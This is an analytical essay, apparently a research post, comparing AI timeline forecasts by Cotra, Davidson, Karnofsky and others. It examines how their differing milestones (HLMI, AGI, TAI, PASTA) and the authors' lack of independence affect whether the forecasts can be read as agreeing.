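Erdil and Besiroglu, whose review Open Philanthropy supported, estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They say Davidson gives a 30% chance of explosive growth conditional on advanced AI, but his conditional figure is 60%, and the 30% already includes the chance that such AI doesn't arrive.

They also estimated how cheap AI workers would have to be, a question Davidson's feedback test doesn't address. Even if technology stopped improving, they calculated, growth would exceed 30% as long as the hardware to replace one worker cost less than

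$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that people save and invest. They used Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. On that assumption, people need to save only about 20% of output, which is a normal rate in Western countries.

But Cotra expected a transformative model to use ten times as much computation as the brain. The hardware would then cost $150,000 per worker, and people would have to save everything they produced. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices if an AI worker needs that much computation. They expect hardware costs to halve about every two and a half years, which would offset the tenfold difference in a little over eight years. The formula leaves out the price of robots and assumes that a rush to buy chips wouldn't raise their price.

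Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections. They thought regulation was unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because countries would have to cooperate for decades despite huge economic and military incentives not to. They estimated that, although shortages of land and energy could eventually stop growth, output could first grow about a hundredfold. They also considered whether AI might automate some tasks much later than others. If this spread a 10,000-fold increase in output over 80 years, growth would average only about 12% a year, well below either threshold. They doubted that automation would take so long, and added that automating the last tasks would have the largest effect because those tasks would be the last bottlenecks.

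In 2025 Epoch AI released GATE, a model that combines investment in chips and software with the gradual automation of work. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of all economically useful tasks, and that it passes 30% a year when AI can do about 50–70% of them. The difference between Cotra's threshold and Davidson's could therefore correspond to a large difference in what AI can do.

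Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles to the model: investors were unsure how much work AI could automate, developers captured only part of the benefit of their research, and displaced workers couldn't move to other tasks. Growth was 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation. This surprised them because they had expected bottlenecks to matter more.

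Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE's near-term predictions are not credible. With its default settings, the model predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. It also implies that the optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 50 times OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate commitment. They offer several possible explanations, including the cost of robots and investors' fears of regulation, but don't know which is the most important. The model omits slow adoption by businesses, which would delay growth, and general improvements in technology, which would speed it up. They conclude that high confidence for or against explosive growth is hard to justify, such as a probability below 1% or above 99% that it happens by the end of the century.

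## How the results were presented as supporting one another

Davidson compared forecasts of different milestones before Karnofsky put them in one table. In a footnote to the priors report, Davidson explains that he gave a figure for 2036 so that readers could compare his probability of AGI with the probability of TAI that Karnofsky had published in 2016. He knew that the terms weren't interchangeable, since he also directs readers to a passage in Cotra's draft on how they are related, but the footnote doesn't adjust either probability for the difference.

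The growth report, published three months later, makes the distinction harder to see. At its start, Davidson calls Cotra's probabilities of TAI "broadly consistent" with expert surveys and with "plausible priors for when TAI might be developed". The survey he cites was about HLMI, and for the priors he cites his own report on AGI.

"Broadly consistent" is a fair description of the figures for 2036, but it's a stretch for those for 2100:

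| | Cotra (TAI) | Davidson, central (AGI) | Davidson, low to high (AGI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 18% | 8% | 1–18% |
| By 2100 | 80% | 20% | 5–35% |

Davidson may have meant that someone could start from his prior and reasonably reach Cotra's numbers after studying other evidence. Bayes' rule indicates how strong that evidence would have to be. It uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

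odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if AI arrives by the date than if it doesn't. Leaving aside the difference in milestones, going from 8% to 18% by 2036 requires a ratio of about 2.5, which one decent argument could provide. Going from 20% to 80% by 2100 requires a ratio of 16, which is a lot of evidence to get from a model whose author called her own weights debatable.

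### Karnofsky's table

Karnofsky published his summary on 7 September 2021. The table below gives the probabilities from his summary table, along with his own forecast. It adds a last column for the milestone each author used.

| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% | HLMI |
| Biological anchors | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% | TAI |
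| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% | AGI |
| Karnofsky's own forecast | more than 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds | TAI |

The table also includes the 2043–2065 range for explosive growth derived from Roodman's curve. From Davidson's growth report, Karnofsky quotes the conclusion that economics gives no good reason to dismiss TAI this century. He leaves out Davidson's central estimate of about a 30% chance of explosive growth by 2100, which would have looked low beside 70% and 80%.

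Karnofsky groups the rows by kind of evidence. He lists the survey and the biological anchors under "Probability estimates for transformative AI". He puts the priors and the growth reports under "Angles on the burden of proof", along with a debate about whether this century is likely to be the most important one and a report on past AI hype. This second group bears on how skeptical a reader should be of the probability estimates.

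This arrangement makes the gap between 20% and 80% easier to defend. Karnofsky concludes from Davidson's prior only that we shouldn't be too surprised if TAI arrives soon, given AI's short history and fast-growing investment. He doesn't claim that the prior confirms the higher figures. He calls his forecast an overall conclusion based on the reports and doesn't claim to have averaged the rows. He discloses that he was co-chief executive of the organization that produced many of the reports. He also says that no robust expert consensus supports even a 10% chance of TAI by 2036.

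He does, though, describe the priors report, which is about AGI, as a forecast based on how long people have been trying to build "transformative AI" (TAI). Davidson counts failures from 1956 because AGI was a central aim of the field from the beginning. The researchers at Dartmouth that year were not trying to raise world economic growth tenfold, so the count applies to TAI only with an extra assumption, such as that AGI and TAI would arrive at about the same time. Outside Open Philanthropy, Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* also pairs the two reports, introducing them as different approaches to forecasting "AI timelines".

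### PASTA and the footnote

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky wrote that the number he would most like a good estimate of was probably the year transformative AI (TAI) arrives. He defined TAI loosely, as AI powerful enough to bring about a new and "qualitatively different" future. To make this more concrete, he focused on PASTA, AI that automates research.

PASTA could be one system or many systems sharing the work. It wouldn't need to cut hair or argue a case in court, and its definition doesn't include a growth rate. Karnofsky's probabilities are for something enough like PASTA to count as transformative. His 2021 forecast is therefore for a slightly different event from Cotra's, although both use the term TAI.

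Karnofsky addresses the mixture of milestones in the footnote to the survey row, where he treats every figure in the chart as a lower bound on the probability of PASTA. He says that the chart simplifies by presenting "one unified set of probabilities", and that he doesn't consider the resulting underestimate a major issue.

If every milestone requires at least PASTA's abilities, the simplification is conservative, because correcting it could only raise the probabilities. But calling the difference minor would require an estimate of how much earlier PASTA would arrive, and Karnofsky doesn't give one.

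### Where the numbers agree

The survey and biological anchors forecasts differ by only about two percentage points for 2036 and ten for 2100, and both give even odds around the middle of the century. They are this close only when the survey's question about tasks is used, because respondents gave much later dates when asked about occupations.

Davidson's prior is far from both, and the gap widens with time. It is less than half of Cotra's figure for 2036 and a quarter of her figure for 2100.

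Karnofsky's own views on what counts as a reasonable forecast show how little he relied on the prior as an estimate. In 2021 he stated ranges around his probabilities, which a commenter who is evidently Karnofsky quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He would have had a hard time understanding a forecast outside them:

| | Karnofsky's forecast | Range he could sympathize with | Davidson's central prior |
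|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% | 8% |
| By 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | 13% |
| By 2100 | two-thirds | one-third to 80–90% | 20% |

The prior is outside the range at all three dates. Davidson left out most of the evidence on purpose and expected readers to update, so this isn't a contradiction, but it means the prior can't count as a third forecast agreeing with the other two. Karnofsky's numbers are much closer to Cotra's, and he wrote elsewhere in the series that his best guesses were similar to hers.

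### How independent the reports were

Agreement is better evidence when forecasters work separately. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of advanced AI by 2100 and then reads two studies that each support it with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the studies are independent, the ratios multiply to 9 and the probability rises to 69%. If the second study just repeats the first, the combined ratio stays at 3 and the probability rises to 43%.

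The reports in the table fall between these cases. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote all of them except the survey, and they helped one another. Karnofsky prompted Davidson's growth report, and Davidson thanks Cotra for "extensive guidance and support throughout". Karnofsky, Cotra, Roodman and Carlsmith commented on the priors report, as did Katja Grace, the survey's first author. Twelve of the 22 people Davidson thanks in the growth report also appear in the priors report's acknowledgments.

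The reports were written by colleagues, and some of their estimates relied on each other. Davidson's prior includes rules based on Cotra's biological anchors, and his 30% probability of explosive growth combines her framework with the survey and the prior.

Colleagues' influence on judgment is harder to trace. Davidson writes that he sometimes used his sense of a reasonable probability of AGI to constrain his inputs, looking for a "reflective equilibrium" between the two. This is sensible when the inputs are so uncertain, but it could let an author who knows what his colleagues expect drift toward their answer without noticing. Davidson knew both Karnofsky's and Cotra's forecasts, but his central estimates ended up well below Cotra's, so he doesn't seem to have drifted very far.

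Cotra's model also leaves a lot of room for judgment. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter who is evidently the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalls replacing each input in her spreadsheet with one he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030, which is 20 years earlier than hers. He accepts that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, but thinks working with this one changed his.

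Outside reviewers checked some of the reports. According to Karnofsky, machine learning researchers reviewed the biological anchors report, economists reviewed the growth report, and academics who work on uncertainty or probability reviewed the priors report. Some reviewers disagreed significantly, but he didn't think any of them had shown that a report contradicted a clear expert consensus. Roodman's model and the report on past hype had no such reviews.

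Different people wrote the published reviews of the three reports, but Ben Garfinkel and Phil Trammell, who reviewed the growth report, had also reviewed drafts of the priors report in depth. Reviewers can find mistakes in a report, but they can't make its inputs independent of a colleague's work.

The survey is arguably the most independent source, because its respondents answered in 2016, years before Open Philanthropy's staff wrote the reports. The agreement on dates therefore comes from two sources, the survey and Cotra's report. Davidson's reports help readers judge whether those dates are absurd, but they add little separate evidence that the dates are right.

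### The 2022 red-teaming exercise

In June 2022 Vasco Grilo and Simon Holm published *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique they wrote for a challenge organized by the group Training for Good. They wanted to know whether Karnofsky had read his sources correctly and whether his forecast followed from them.

They found no serious errors on the first point. They read 25% by 2036 from the survey's chart, whereas Karnofsky had about 20%, and they put Cotra's median at 2050 instead of 2055. A commenter, Peter Wildeford, explained that her spreadsheet gave 2053, so the two dates are probably different roundings of that figure.

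To test the forecast itself, Grilo and Holm took the survey, the biological anchors and the priors, the three sources they thought gave a numerical forecast for the year of TAI. They fitted curves to each source's probabilities for 2036 and 2100, then combined the curves in several ways. One method averaged the curves. Another treated them as separate measurements of the same date, which gives a narrower result. With lognormal curves, which allow a long tail of late dates, they got:

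| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 25% | 41% | 69% |
| Biological anchors | 18% | 40% | 80% |
| Priors | 8% | 11% | 18% |
| Weighted average of the curves | 19% | 39% | 74% |
| Combined as measurements of one date | 8% | 27% | 77% |
| Karnofsky | more than 10% | 50% | 67% |

Grilo and Holm concluded that Karnofsky's forecast was consistent with its sources. The probabilities they fitted for 2060 are all below his 50%, but they thought this was reasonable, partly because they had fitted the curves only to the other two dates. The survey and Cotra's report both give about 50% or more by 2060, so the curves are too low for that year.

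The weights are a bigger problem, because Davidson's priors counted for very little. Each source's weight was proportional to 1/σ², where σ measures how widely its fitted curve spreads across possible dates (on a logarithmic scale). Davidson's probability rises so slowly that the curve fitted to it is extremely wide, so the priors got only 5% of the weight, compared with 65% for the biological anchors and 30% for the survey.

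A wide spread can mean that a forecast is vague, but it can also accurately reflect a lack of evidence. The rule doesn't measure the sources' reliability, and here it nearly removes the only one that disagrees. With equal weights, the three sources average about 15% by 2036, 38% by 2060 and 57% by 2100. Karnofsky's "more than 10%" still fits, but his other two figures are about ten points above the average.

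The method that treats the curves as measurements of one date also assumes that the sources are independent and measure the same thing, and neither assumption is quite true. Grilo and Holm describe the whole calculation as mainly a sense check, and it works as one. It shows that a person who trusts the survey and Cotra much more than the prior could reach Karnofsky's numbers, but it doesn't justify those numbers.

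They asked Karnofsky to state how much weight he gave each source, in numbers or words. They also wanted a clearer definition of TAI, either a list of criteria or a single condition like Cotra's growth rate, so that people could compare his forecast with others and eventually check it.

Grilo and Holm mostly agreed with his footnote. They thought that HLMI and AGI would each bring PASTA, but they were less sure that Cotra's milestone would, and noted that PASTA might be more capable than AGI under some definitions. They also questioned his remark that the underestimate wasn't a major issue. They wrote that it could be a major issue if PASTA is likely to arrive materially earlier than the milestones in the reports, and that he should have justified the claim.

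### The dispute over an institutional view

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted on 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky asked for evidence against his account of what Open Philanthropy had believed. He wrote that as late as 2020 its position seemed to center on Cotra's report, which he described as putting the median for AGI 30 years away. He recalled staff telling him in person that the report was representative of the organization's view, and he thought such beliefs had controlled its funding.

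Cotra wrote in 2020 that her draft did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. Yudkowsky considered such disclaimers irrelevant, because an organization can tolerate dissent and still act on one set of beliefs.

The replies were divided. Owen Cotton-Barratt answered on 21 December that he had seen the reports as earnest attempts by staff to work out what was true and let others engage with their reasoning. The next day the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that he had the impression that people around the organization generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast.

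On LessWrong, a researcher who had worked at a center funded by Open Philanthropy thought it was reasonable to say the organization had a median timeline of about 30 years in 2020, though this threw away "tons of detail". The researcher noted that only the biological anchors report had that median and that the priors report implied much later dates. Another commenter said that many of the staff had expected AI in less than 30 years and had deliberately funded work that would matter most if it came early. This commenter thought nobody could speak coherently about what "Open Phil believed".

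These recollections come from five years later and don't necessarily conflict, since an organization can have no official forecast and still have a typical one that outsiders learn to expect. But they suggest that the people around the reports disagreed more than the shared acknowledgments imply. The philosopher Toby Ord, who commented on Davidson's priors report, wrote on 22 December that he had put his median for AGI at 2034 in a 2017 exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The eight medians he reported from the exercise ranged from 2024 to 2079.

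The commenter who is evidently Karnofsky didn't defend a single institutional forecast either. By then he gave a better than even chance by 2036, and even by about 2031. But he argued that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had been enough to justify urgent action, and that good decisions don't always require good predictions. If so, a much weaker forecast than the table's even odds by 2060 would have been enough to justify the organization's grantmaking.

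The dispute also confused the milestones again. Matthew Barnett pointed out on 25 December that Cotra had forecast transformative AI, not AGI. He still considered a median of about 2050 reasonable for transformative AI, and put his own at around 2045. Karnofsky's apparent reply contains the same error as Yudkowsky's post, describing his earlier forecast as a chance of "AGI by 2036" although the 2021 passage it quotes is about transformative AI.

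## What has to be true for the forecasts to be compared

In a footnote, Karnofsky treats every probability in his table as a lower bound on the probability of PASTA, AI that automates research. This is right only if reaching any of the other milestones means that PASTA has been built too. One way to test this is to ask whether people could reach the milestone without anyone having built PASTA. If that is far-fetched, the forecast for the milestone is a good lower bound, but if it might well happen, the bound should be lower.

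### Human-level machines and automated research

HLMI covers every task, including the desk and laboratory work involved in research, so machines that met the definition could do research. The exceptions are contrived. For example, the definition ignores any advantage that comes simply from being human, and drug trials need human volunteers. If volunteering counts as an activity that speeds up medicine, HLMI could fall slightly short of PASTA, but the difference would be unimportant.

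The implication is less secure when applied to respondents' forecasts. They expected AI research to be automated more than 40 years after HLMI. PASTA arguably includes AI research, since better AI is one way to speed up science. If it does, PASTA can't arrive before machines can do AI research. The HLMI answers then imply at least an even chance of PASTA by 2061, while the answers about AI researchers imply less than an even chance by that year. Using the survey's 50% as a floor for PASTA therefore means relying on respondents' answers about every task rather than their answers about AI research.

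### AGI and automated research

Davidson's examples of what AI couldn't yet do in 2021 include running a company, writing a novel and conducting scientific research, so he evidently meant AGI to cover research. But his definition is limited to cognitive tasks, and science also needs people to do physical work, such as handling cells, wiring up instruments and building telescopes.

On a strict reading, AGI could exist without PASTA if programs matched the best scientists at reading, theorizing and planning experiments while robots remained clumsy. If a typical project used to take ten months of thought and two months of laboratory work, and thinking now took almost no time, the project would take two months and science would move six times as fast. If the project used to take six months of each, science would move only twice as fast. In both cases technicians would still do the laboratory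 work, so machines wouldn't have automated all the human activities that research needs.

Karnofsky seems to have intended a looser reading. To illustrate how developers might train PASTA, he imagines an AI whose moves include downloading papers, adding notes to a file and writing instructions for experiments. The AI does all of this on a computer, and presumably someone else carries out the instructions. He also argues that a scarcity of human minds holds back innovation. If he is right, AGI removes that obstacle and counts as PASTA for his purposes. His account fits mathematics and software better than biology or particle physics, and Davidson lists physical experiments among the things that could slow growth even after AI can replace workers.

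The definition of AGI also requires programs to be able to do "virtually any" cognitive task, not every one. If the exceptions were the most original parts of research, programs could qualify as AGI without being able to replace scientists.

Still, if AGI arrived before PASTA, the gap between them would probably be short. Scientists whose thinking was no longer needed could work in laboratories, and AGI could help design better robots. The AGI forecast therefore gives a fairly good earliest date for PASTA, with some allowance for a delay in fields that depend on experiments.

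### TAI and automated research

Cotra defines TAI by its effect on growth, so TAI guarantees PASTA only if growth can't rise tenfold without automated research. Davidson comes close to defending this claim. After comparing several economic models, he concludes that explosive growth would require AI to greatly speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks in production, research and development, and putting new technologies to use.

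However, his own growth model allows an exception. If machines did the farming, driving, building and cooking and made more machines, while people did all the science, growth would still keep accelerating, because a much richer society would give its scientists far more equipment. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that sufficiently cheap AI workers could push growth above 30% even if technology did not improve.

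It is hard to say how likely such a world is. An AI system that could replace engineers and managers could probably do much of a scientist's work too. But Cotra told Filan, the host of AXRP, that a transformative model could be superhuman at some things and have gaps elsewhere. She thought a "virtual human" that could do a remote employee's job would be sufficient for TAI but not quite necessary. If research is one of the gaps, TAI arrives without PASTA. Many of the survey's respondents expected computing and mathematical jobs to be among the last that machines take over, so they might find TAI without PASTA easier to imagine than Karnofsky does.

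AI could also meet Cotra's definition through a single invention. For example, it might master one branch of chemistry and make atomically precise manufacturing possible while people continued to do most other research. That would not qualify as PASTA, which has to automate essentially all research.

Suppose a reader thinks that one in five worlds with TAI would lack PASTA. Cotra's probabilities of TAI by 2036, 2050 and 2100 then imply minimum probabilities for PASTA of about 14%, 40% and 64%. Karnofsky's estimate of two-thirds by 2100 is just above the 64% minimum. If he had fully accepted Cotra's 80% and also believed that TAI guarantees PASTA, his estimate should have been at least 80%. The most likely explanation is that he discounted her figure, which was reasonable but means that her forecast didn't set a minimum for his.

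### Explosive growth and AI

A forecast of explosive growth gives a minimum probability for TAI only if AI would cause the growth. Karnofsky argues that anything that greatly increased the number of minds working on science could cause explosive growth, such as "digital people", which are computer copies of human minds. If engineers learned to copy brains before they learned to build advanced AI, the economy could grow explosively without TAI.

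Davidson's estimates make this a remote possibility. About 27 points of his roughly 28% probability of explosive growth by 2100 come from scenarios with a virtual worker. Such a system could also do most research, so almost all of that probability involves something close to PASTA. It also implies at least about a 27% chance of a virtual worker by 2100, which is weaker than the 45% chance he had already given it by 2080.

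Roodman's curve applies only once AI can replace workers, so it isn't evidence of when AI will arrive. His 50% chance by 2043 therefore can't be used to set a much higher minimum probability.

### From PASTA to a changed world

The footnote's argument holds only if the other milestones imply PASTA. Anyone who treats a forecast date for PASTA as the date when the world changes also has to assume the reverse, that PASTA would soon bring about TAI.

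Karnofsky bases his argument for this on a feedback loop. PASTA systems could copy themselves and run at different speeds. They would have ideas for making more and better PASTA systems, which would then have further ideas. Existing computers can't sustain the loop because people still do essential parts of the work. He writes that PASTA "could" cause explosive progress, and thinks this is especially likely if the systems are at least as good as people at finding cheaper ways to make more PASTA.

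Cost is one reason the loop might not start. HLMI and AGI must both cost no more than human workers, but the definition of PASTA has no cost requirement. If the first such system were ten times as expensive as the scientists it could replace, it would still count as PASTA, but hardly anyone would use it.

Automated scientists might also design drugs and machines faster than anyone could test or build them. In Davidson's growth model, automating research alone isn't enough for lasting acceleration. Davidson also discusses work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which automating a fixed set of tasks boosts growth only temporarily. In their work, a single essential task that machines can't do is enough to prevent explosive growth. That task might be one people want a person to do, such as caring for the sick. Davidson replies that businesses might reorganize their work to avoid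 such tasks.

The world might also change without economic growth. Karnofsky warns that PASTA could produce technology capable of wiping out humanity, such as bioweapons or robot armies. Human extinction would meet his loose definition of TAI but not Cotra's, because the economy wouldn't be growing. PASTA is therefore more likely to lead to TAI under his definition than under hers.

The footnote's margin of safety depends on PASTA arriving before the other milestones, because the table underestimates the probability of PASTA only to that extent. A longer interval makes the margin larger, but it also makes it more misleading to treat a date for PASTA as the date of an economic transformation. If there would be no interval, the table doesn't underestimate PASTA and the same date applies to both, but there is no margin of safety.

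### What a low prior can rule out

Karnofsky uses Davidson's prior for AGI to conclude only that we shouldn't be too surprised if TAI arrives soon. That conclusion still holds if by TAI he means PASTA. If AGI would bring PASTA, an 8% prior for AGI by 2036 means a prior of at least 8% for PASTA by then.

PASTA is an easier milestone than AGI, so Davidson's 20% prior for AGI by 2100 sets only a minimum for the probability of PASTA by then. Someone could consistently give AGI 20% and PASTA 60%, just as a person can doubt that a student will get a perfect score and still expect her to pass. A skeptic therefore can't use the 20% prior to argue that a two-thirds forecast for PASTA needs a lot of evidence.

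How much this helps Karnofsky depends on how much easier PASTA is. Davidson didn't estimate a first-trial probability for PASTA, but the table below applies his formula to several possible values, using calendar years since 1956. The last column gives the likelihood ratio the remaining evidence would need to raise the probability for 2100 to two-thirds.

| First-trial probability | By 2036 | By 2100 | Likelihood ratio needed |
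|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 (Davidson's central estimate for AGI) | 4% | 18% | 9 |
| 1/150 | 7% | 27% | 5 |
| 1/100 | 9% | 33% | 4 |
| 1/50 | 12% | 41% | 3 |

If PASTA is three times as likely as AGI to succeed in its first year of research, the evidence needed falls by more than half, but some is still needed. Davidson thought it would be hard to justify a first-trial probability above 1/50 for AGI. Even Laplace's rule, which assumes an absurd 50% chance of success in the first year, gives only a 55% chance by 2100 if each calendar year counts as a trial. Fast growth in research and computation would raise these figures somewhat.

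The prior therefore doesn't contradict Karnofsky's forecast, and it is a weaker objection than the gap between 20% and two-thirds suggests. To pursue the objection, a skeptic would have to construct a prior for PASTA itself. That prior would depend heavily on the choice of first-trial probability, and Davidson's reference classes are probably too rough to distinguish 1/300 from 1/100.

### What growth economics can rule out

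The economic objections in Davidson's growth report apply directly to TAI, which Cotra defines by its effect on economic growth. They apply less to PASTA, which could exist even if the economy grew by only 3% a year.

Suppose someone gives PASTA a probability *p* and thinks that, if it arrives, it has a probability *g* of causing explosive growth. If nothing else could cause such growth, and they then learn that it will never happen, their probability of PASTA should fall to

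p(1 − g) / [p(1 − g) + (1 − p)]

Proof that explosive growth was impossible would reduce the probability of Cotra's TAI to zero but leave PASTA close to even odds. With *p* at two-thirds and *g* at 60%, Davidson's figure for a virtual worker, the probability of PASTA would be about 44%. With *g* at one-third, his lower bound for AI robots that can do any job, it would be about 57%.

Davidson finds no good economic reason to dismiss TAI, which removes an objection that was always weaker against PASTA. In his earlier report on priors, he similarly writes that economic reasons to doubt faster growth may reduce the probability of AGI. This is true only to the extent that AGI would raise growth.

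### Stages, evidence and conditions

The forecasts also refer to different stages of a technology, so their dates would differ even if every milestone described the same machine. Cotra's forecast is for the year when someone can afford the computation, the survey's is for when machines could do the work, and Roodman's is for when output actually grows.

A model that is affordable to train still takes time to train. Filan raised this with Cotra, using the example of a 10³⁰ FLOP training run on a computer that performs 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which would take about 300 years. Cotra replied that she hadn't studied the problem much but suspected the delay would be short, because developers can process a lot of training data at once. With 100 million examples, they might process 100,000 at a time and need only 1,000 sequential steps. She was less sure this would work for the evolution anchor or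 for models that need very long trials, and thought training time might push some of the later dates in her forecast even later. By her own account, her proxy could be wrong in either direction, and training time is one more possible source of delay.

People must then put the finished system to use. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, electricity took 40 years to produce growth. With the same delay, AI built in 2060 would not produce growth until 2100. The article also describes the view, common in San Francisco, that AI will outpace earlier technologies because it can automate invention. None of the documents in Karnofsky's table argues that adoption would be immediate. Cotra's definition and the survey's question both set adoption aside, and Davidson allows 20 years between a virtual worker and explosive growth.

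Widespread use of AI may not show up in economic statistics right away. Inference Magazine cites the economist Robert Solow's remark that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. They appeared there in the mid-1990s. A forecast of when AI could cause growth therefore gives an earlier date than a forecast of when statisticians can measure it, and the growth might never happen. The delay needn't be the same for AI that does most jobs as it was for office computers, but a forecaster still has to choose a figure for it.

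Davidson's prior leaves out most of the evidence, so it needs a different kind of conversion. Davidson doesn't defend reading it as a complete forecast, and the missing evidence could make the date earlier or later. When he explains how to update on that evidence, he describes Cotra's report as giving probabilities of AGI, so the update changes the milestone as well as the evidence.

Finally, the survey asked about a world in which science continues without major disruption, but Karnofsky's table reports the answers without stating this condition. If there were a one-in-ten chance that a war or another disaster would prevent HLMI by 2060, the survey's 50% for that year would become 45%. The correction can only lower the probability, and none of the documents argues that it is small enough to ignore.

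### Whether the differences are minor

The best argument for Karnofsky's view that the underestimate is minor is that the milestones may be close together. Cotra told Filan that a virtual human didn't seem far more capable than TAI requires, and that a system much less capable than a person in many respects wouldn't be transformative. This puts TAI near AGI. If PASTA also speeds up AI research, it could within a few years produce the capabilities still needed for AGI.

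A five-year difference between two definitions seems trivial next to the uncertainty within each report. Cotra's estimates of the computation needed for a transformative model span about 22 orders of magnitude, and she told Filan that she was uncertain between roughly 10 and 80 years. She thought the uncertainty inside her model was larger than the uncertainty about whether the model was too early or too late. Davidson's plausible range for the probability of AGI by 2036 is 1% to 18%.

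It may not have affected Open Philanthropy's decisions much either. According to Cotra, the organization cared most about whether TAI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If its staff had found no plausible story for TAI within 30 years, they would have put more into slow-acting work, such as programs for high school students. Cotra's 18% probability of TAI by 2036 was already enough to justify the more urgent strategy, and a higher probability for PASTA would only have strengthened the case for it.

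The main argument against Karnofsky's view is that a consistent error matters even when the range is wide. If a bathroom scale's readings vary by five pounds and are also consistently three pounds too low, the average of many readings will still be three pounds too low. In the same way, a gap between milestones shifts the whole forecast in one direction.

The gap between milestones matters most for the early dates. If PASTA arrives ten years before TAI in every scenario, its probability by 2036 equals Cotra's probability of TAI by 2046. A straight line between her figures for 2036 and 2050 puts that at about 40%, more than twice her 18% for TAI by 2036. If instead the world changes ten years after TAI, the probability of a changed world by 2036 equals her probability of TAI by 2026, which is below 10%. A ten-year gap matters much less for 2100, because her probabilities rise by only about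 six percentage points per decade in the second half of the century.

Davidson's growth report contains some evidence of how much definitions matter. In discussing whether AI could arrive in time to cause explosive growth this century, he describes both Cotra's forecast and his own as forecasts of "human-level AI", with hers giving about 70% by 2080 and his about 15%. For the survey, he gives about 30% or 60% by the same year, depending on the wording. Wording alone makes a difference of 30 points, more than half the 55-point gap between two reports that used entirely different methods.

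Karnofsky's remark is therefore reasonable as a claim about this century but harder to defend as a claim about 2036. It also covers only the corrections that make PASTA more likely. Corrections for adoption, measurement and disruption make it less likely that the world will have changed by a given date, and the two kinds may not cancel out.

In the table below, "earlier" means that correcting for the assumption would move the date closer to the present, and "later" means it would move the date further away.

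| Conversion | Effect on the date | Support |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI to PASTA | Same or earlier | Almost true by definition, but respondents gave a late date for automating AI research |
| AGI to PASTA | Same or earlier if thinking is enough, later if research also needs robots | Karnofsky treats minds as the bottleneck |
| TAI to PASTA | Earlier if growth requires automated research, otherwise unclear | Davidson thinks it probably does, but his model allows an exception |
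| Explosive growth to TAI | Earlier, unless something else causes the growth | Davidson attributes nearly all of his probability to AI |
| PASTA to TAI | Later | Karnofsky argues that PASTA could cause explosive progress, not that it must |
| Affordable to built | Either, with delays from training time and data | Cotra defends it as a proxy |
| Built to deployed | Later | Nobody defends immediate adoption, and Davidson allows 20 years |
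| Potential to measured growth | Later, or never | None |
| Prior to complete forecast | Either | Davidson warns against treating them as the same |
| Survey without its no-disruption condition | Later | None |

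## Evidence on how far apart the milestones lie

When two authors give dates for different milestones, the gap between the dates may partly reflect disagreement between the authors. Asking the same people about both milestones avoids this problem. A few surveys and one forecasting tournament have done this, and their results vary widely. One crowd of forecasters expected about a month between AGI and very fast growth, while another thought AGI likely this century and such growth very unlikely.

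### What AI researchers expected after HLMI

In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely it was that global technological progress would speed up dramatically once HLMI existed. The median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within 30 years. Expectations varied widely even within the field, with the middle half of the two-year answers ranging from 5% to 50%.

Grace and colleagues report the same two medians for 2022 and 2023. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance moved 14 years earlier, but the median answers about what would follow it did not change. Respondents may have had a settled opinion about how AI would affect research, or they may have chosen round numbers because they had no firm opinion.

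Other respondents estimated the chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and within 30 years. The median estimates were 10% for two years and, depending on the survey edition, 50% or 60% for 30 years. Respondents thus thought a dramatic speed-up in technology was more likely than vastly superhuman AI. This fits Karnofsky's focus on PASTA, since it suggests that machines could transform research even if they were only about as good as people.

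A third question presented an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. A straight line between the two-year and 30-year answers gives only about a 26% chance of a speed-up within five years. The answers don't strictly conflict, because the argument claimed only that the loop "could" have this effect. But quoting only the answer to the third question would suggest a shorter gap than quoting only the other two.

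Estimates also depend on which experts are surveyed. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the survey that Karnofsky consulted in 2016, includes a similar question about machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that it would follow HLMI within 30 years was 75%. The median was 90% among people who had attended conferences on AGI and 50% among highly cited AI researchers. The mean for all respondents was only 62%, because some of them gave very low answers.

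None of these questions covers economic growth, which could speed up later than invention does, or not at all. The 80% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the chance of an economic transformation within 30 years than as an estimate of it, unless the economy could take off without faster technological progress.

### A worked conversion

The survey's figures can be used to turn a forecast of HLMI into a forecast of what comes after it. The calculation below is an illustration, and no respondent gave its results. It starts from Karnofsky's reading of the survey, a 20% chance of HLMI by 2036 and 50% by 2060, and makes these assumptions:

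- HLMI could not arrive before 2021, and its probability rises in a straight line between the dates given.
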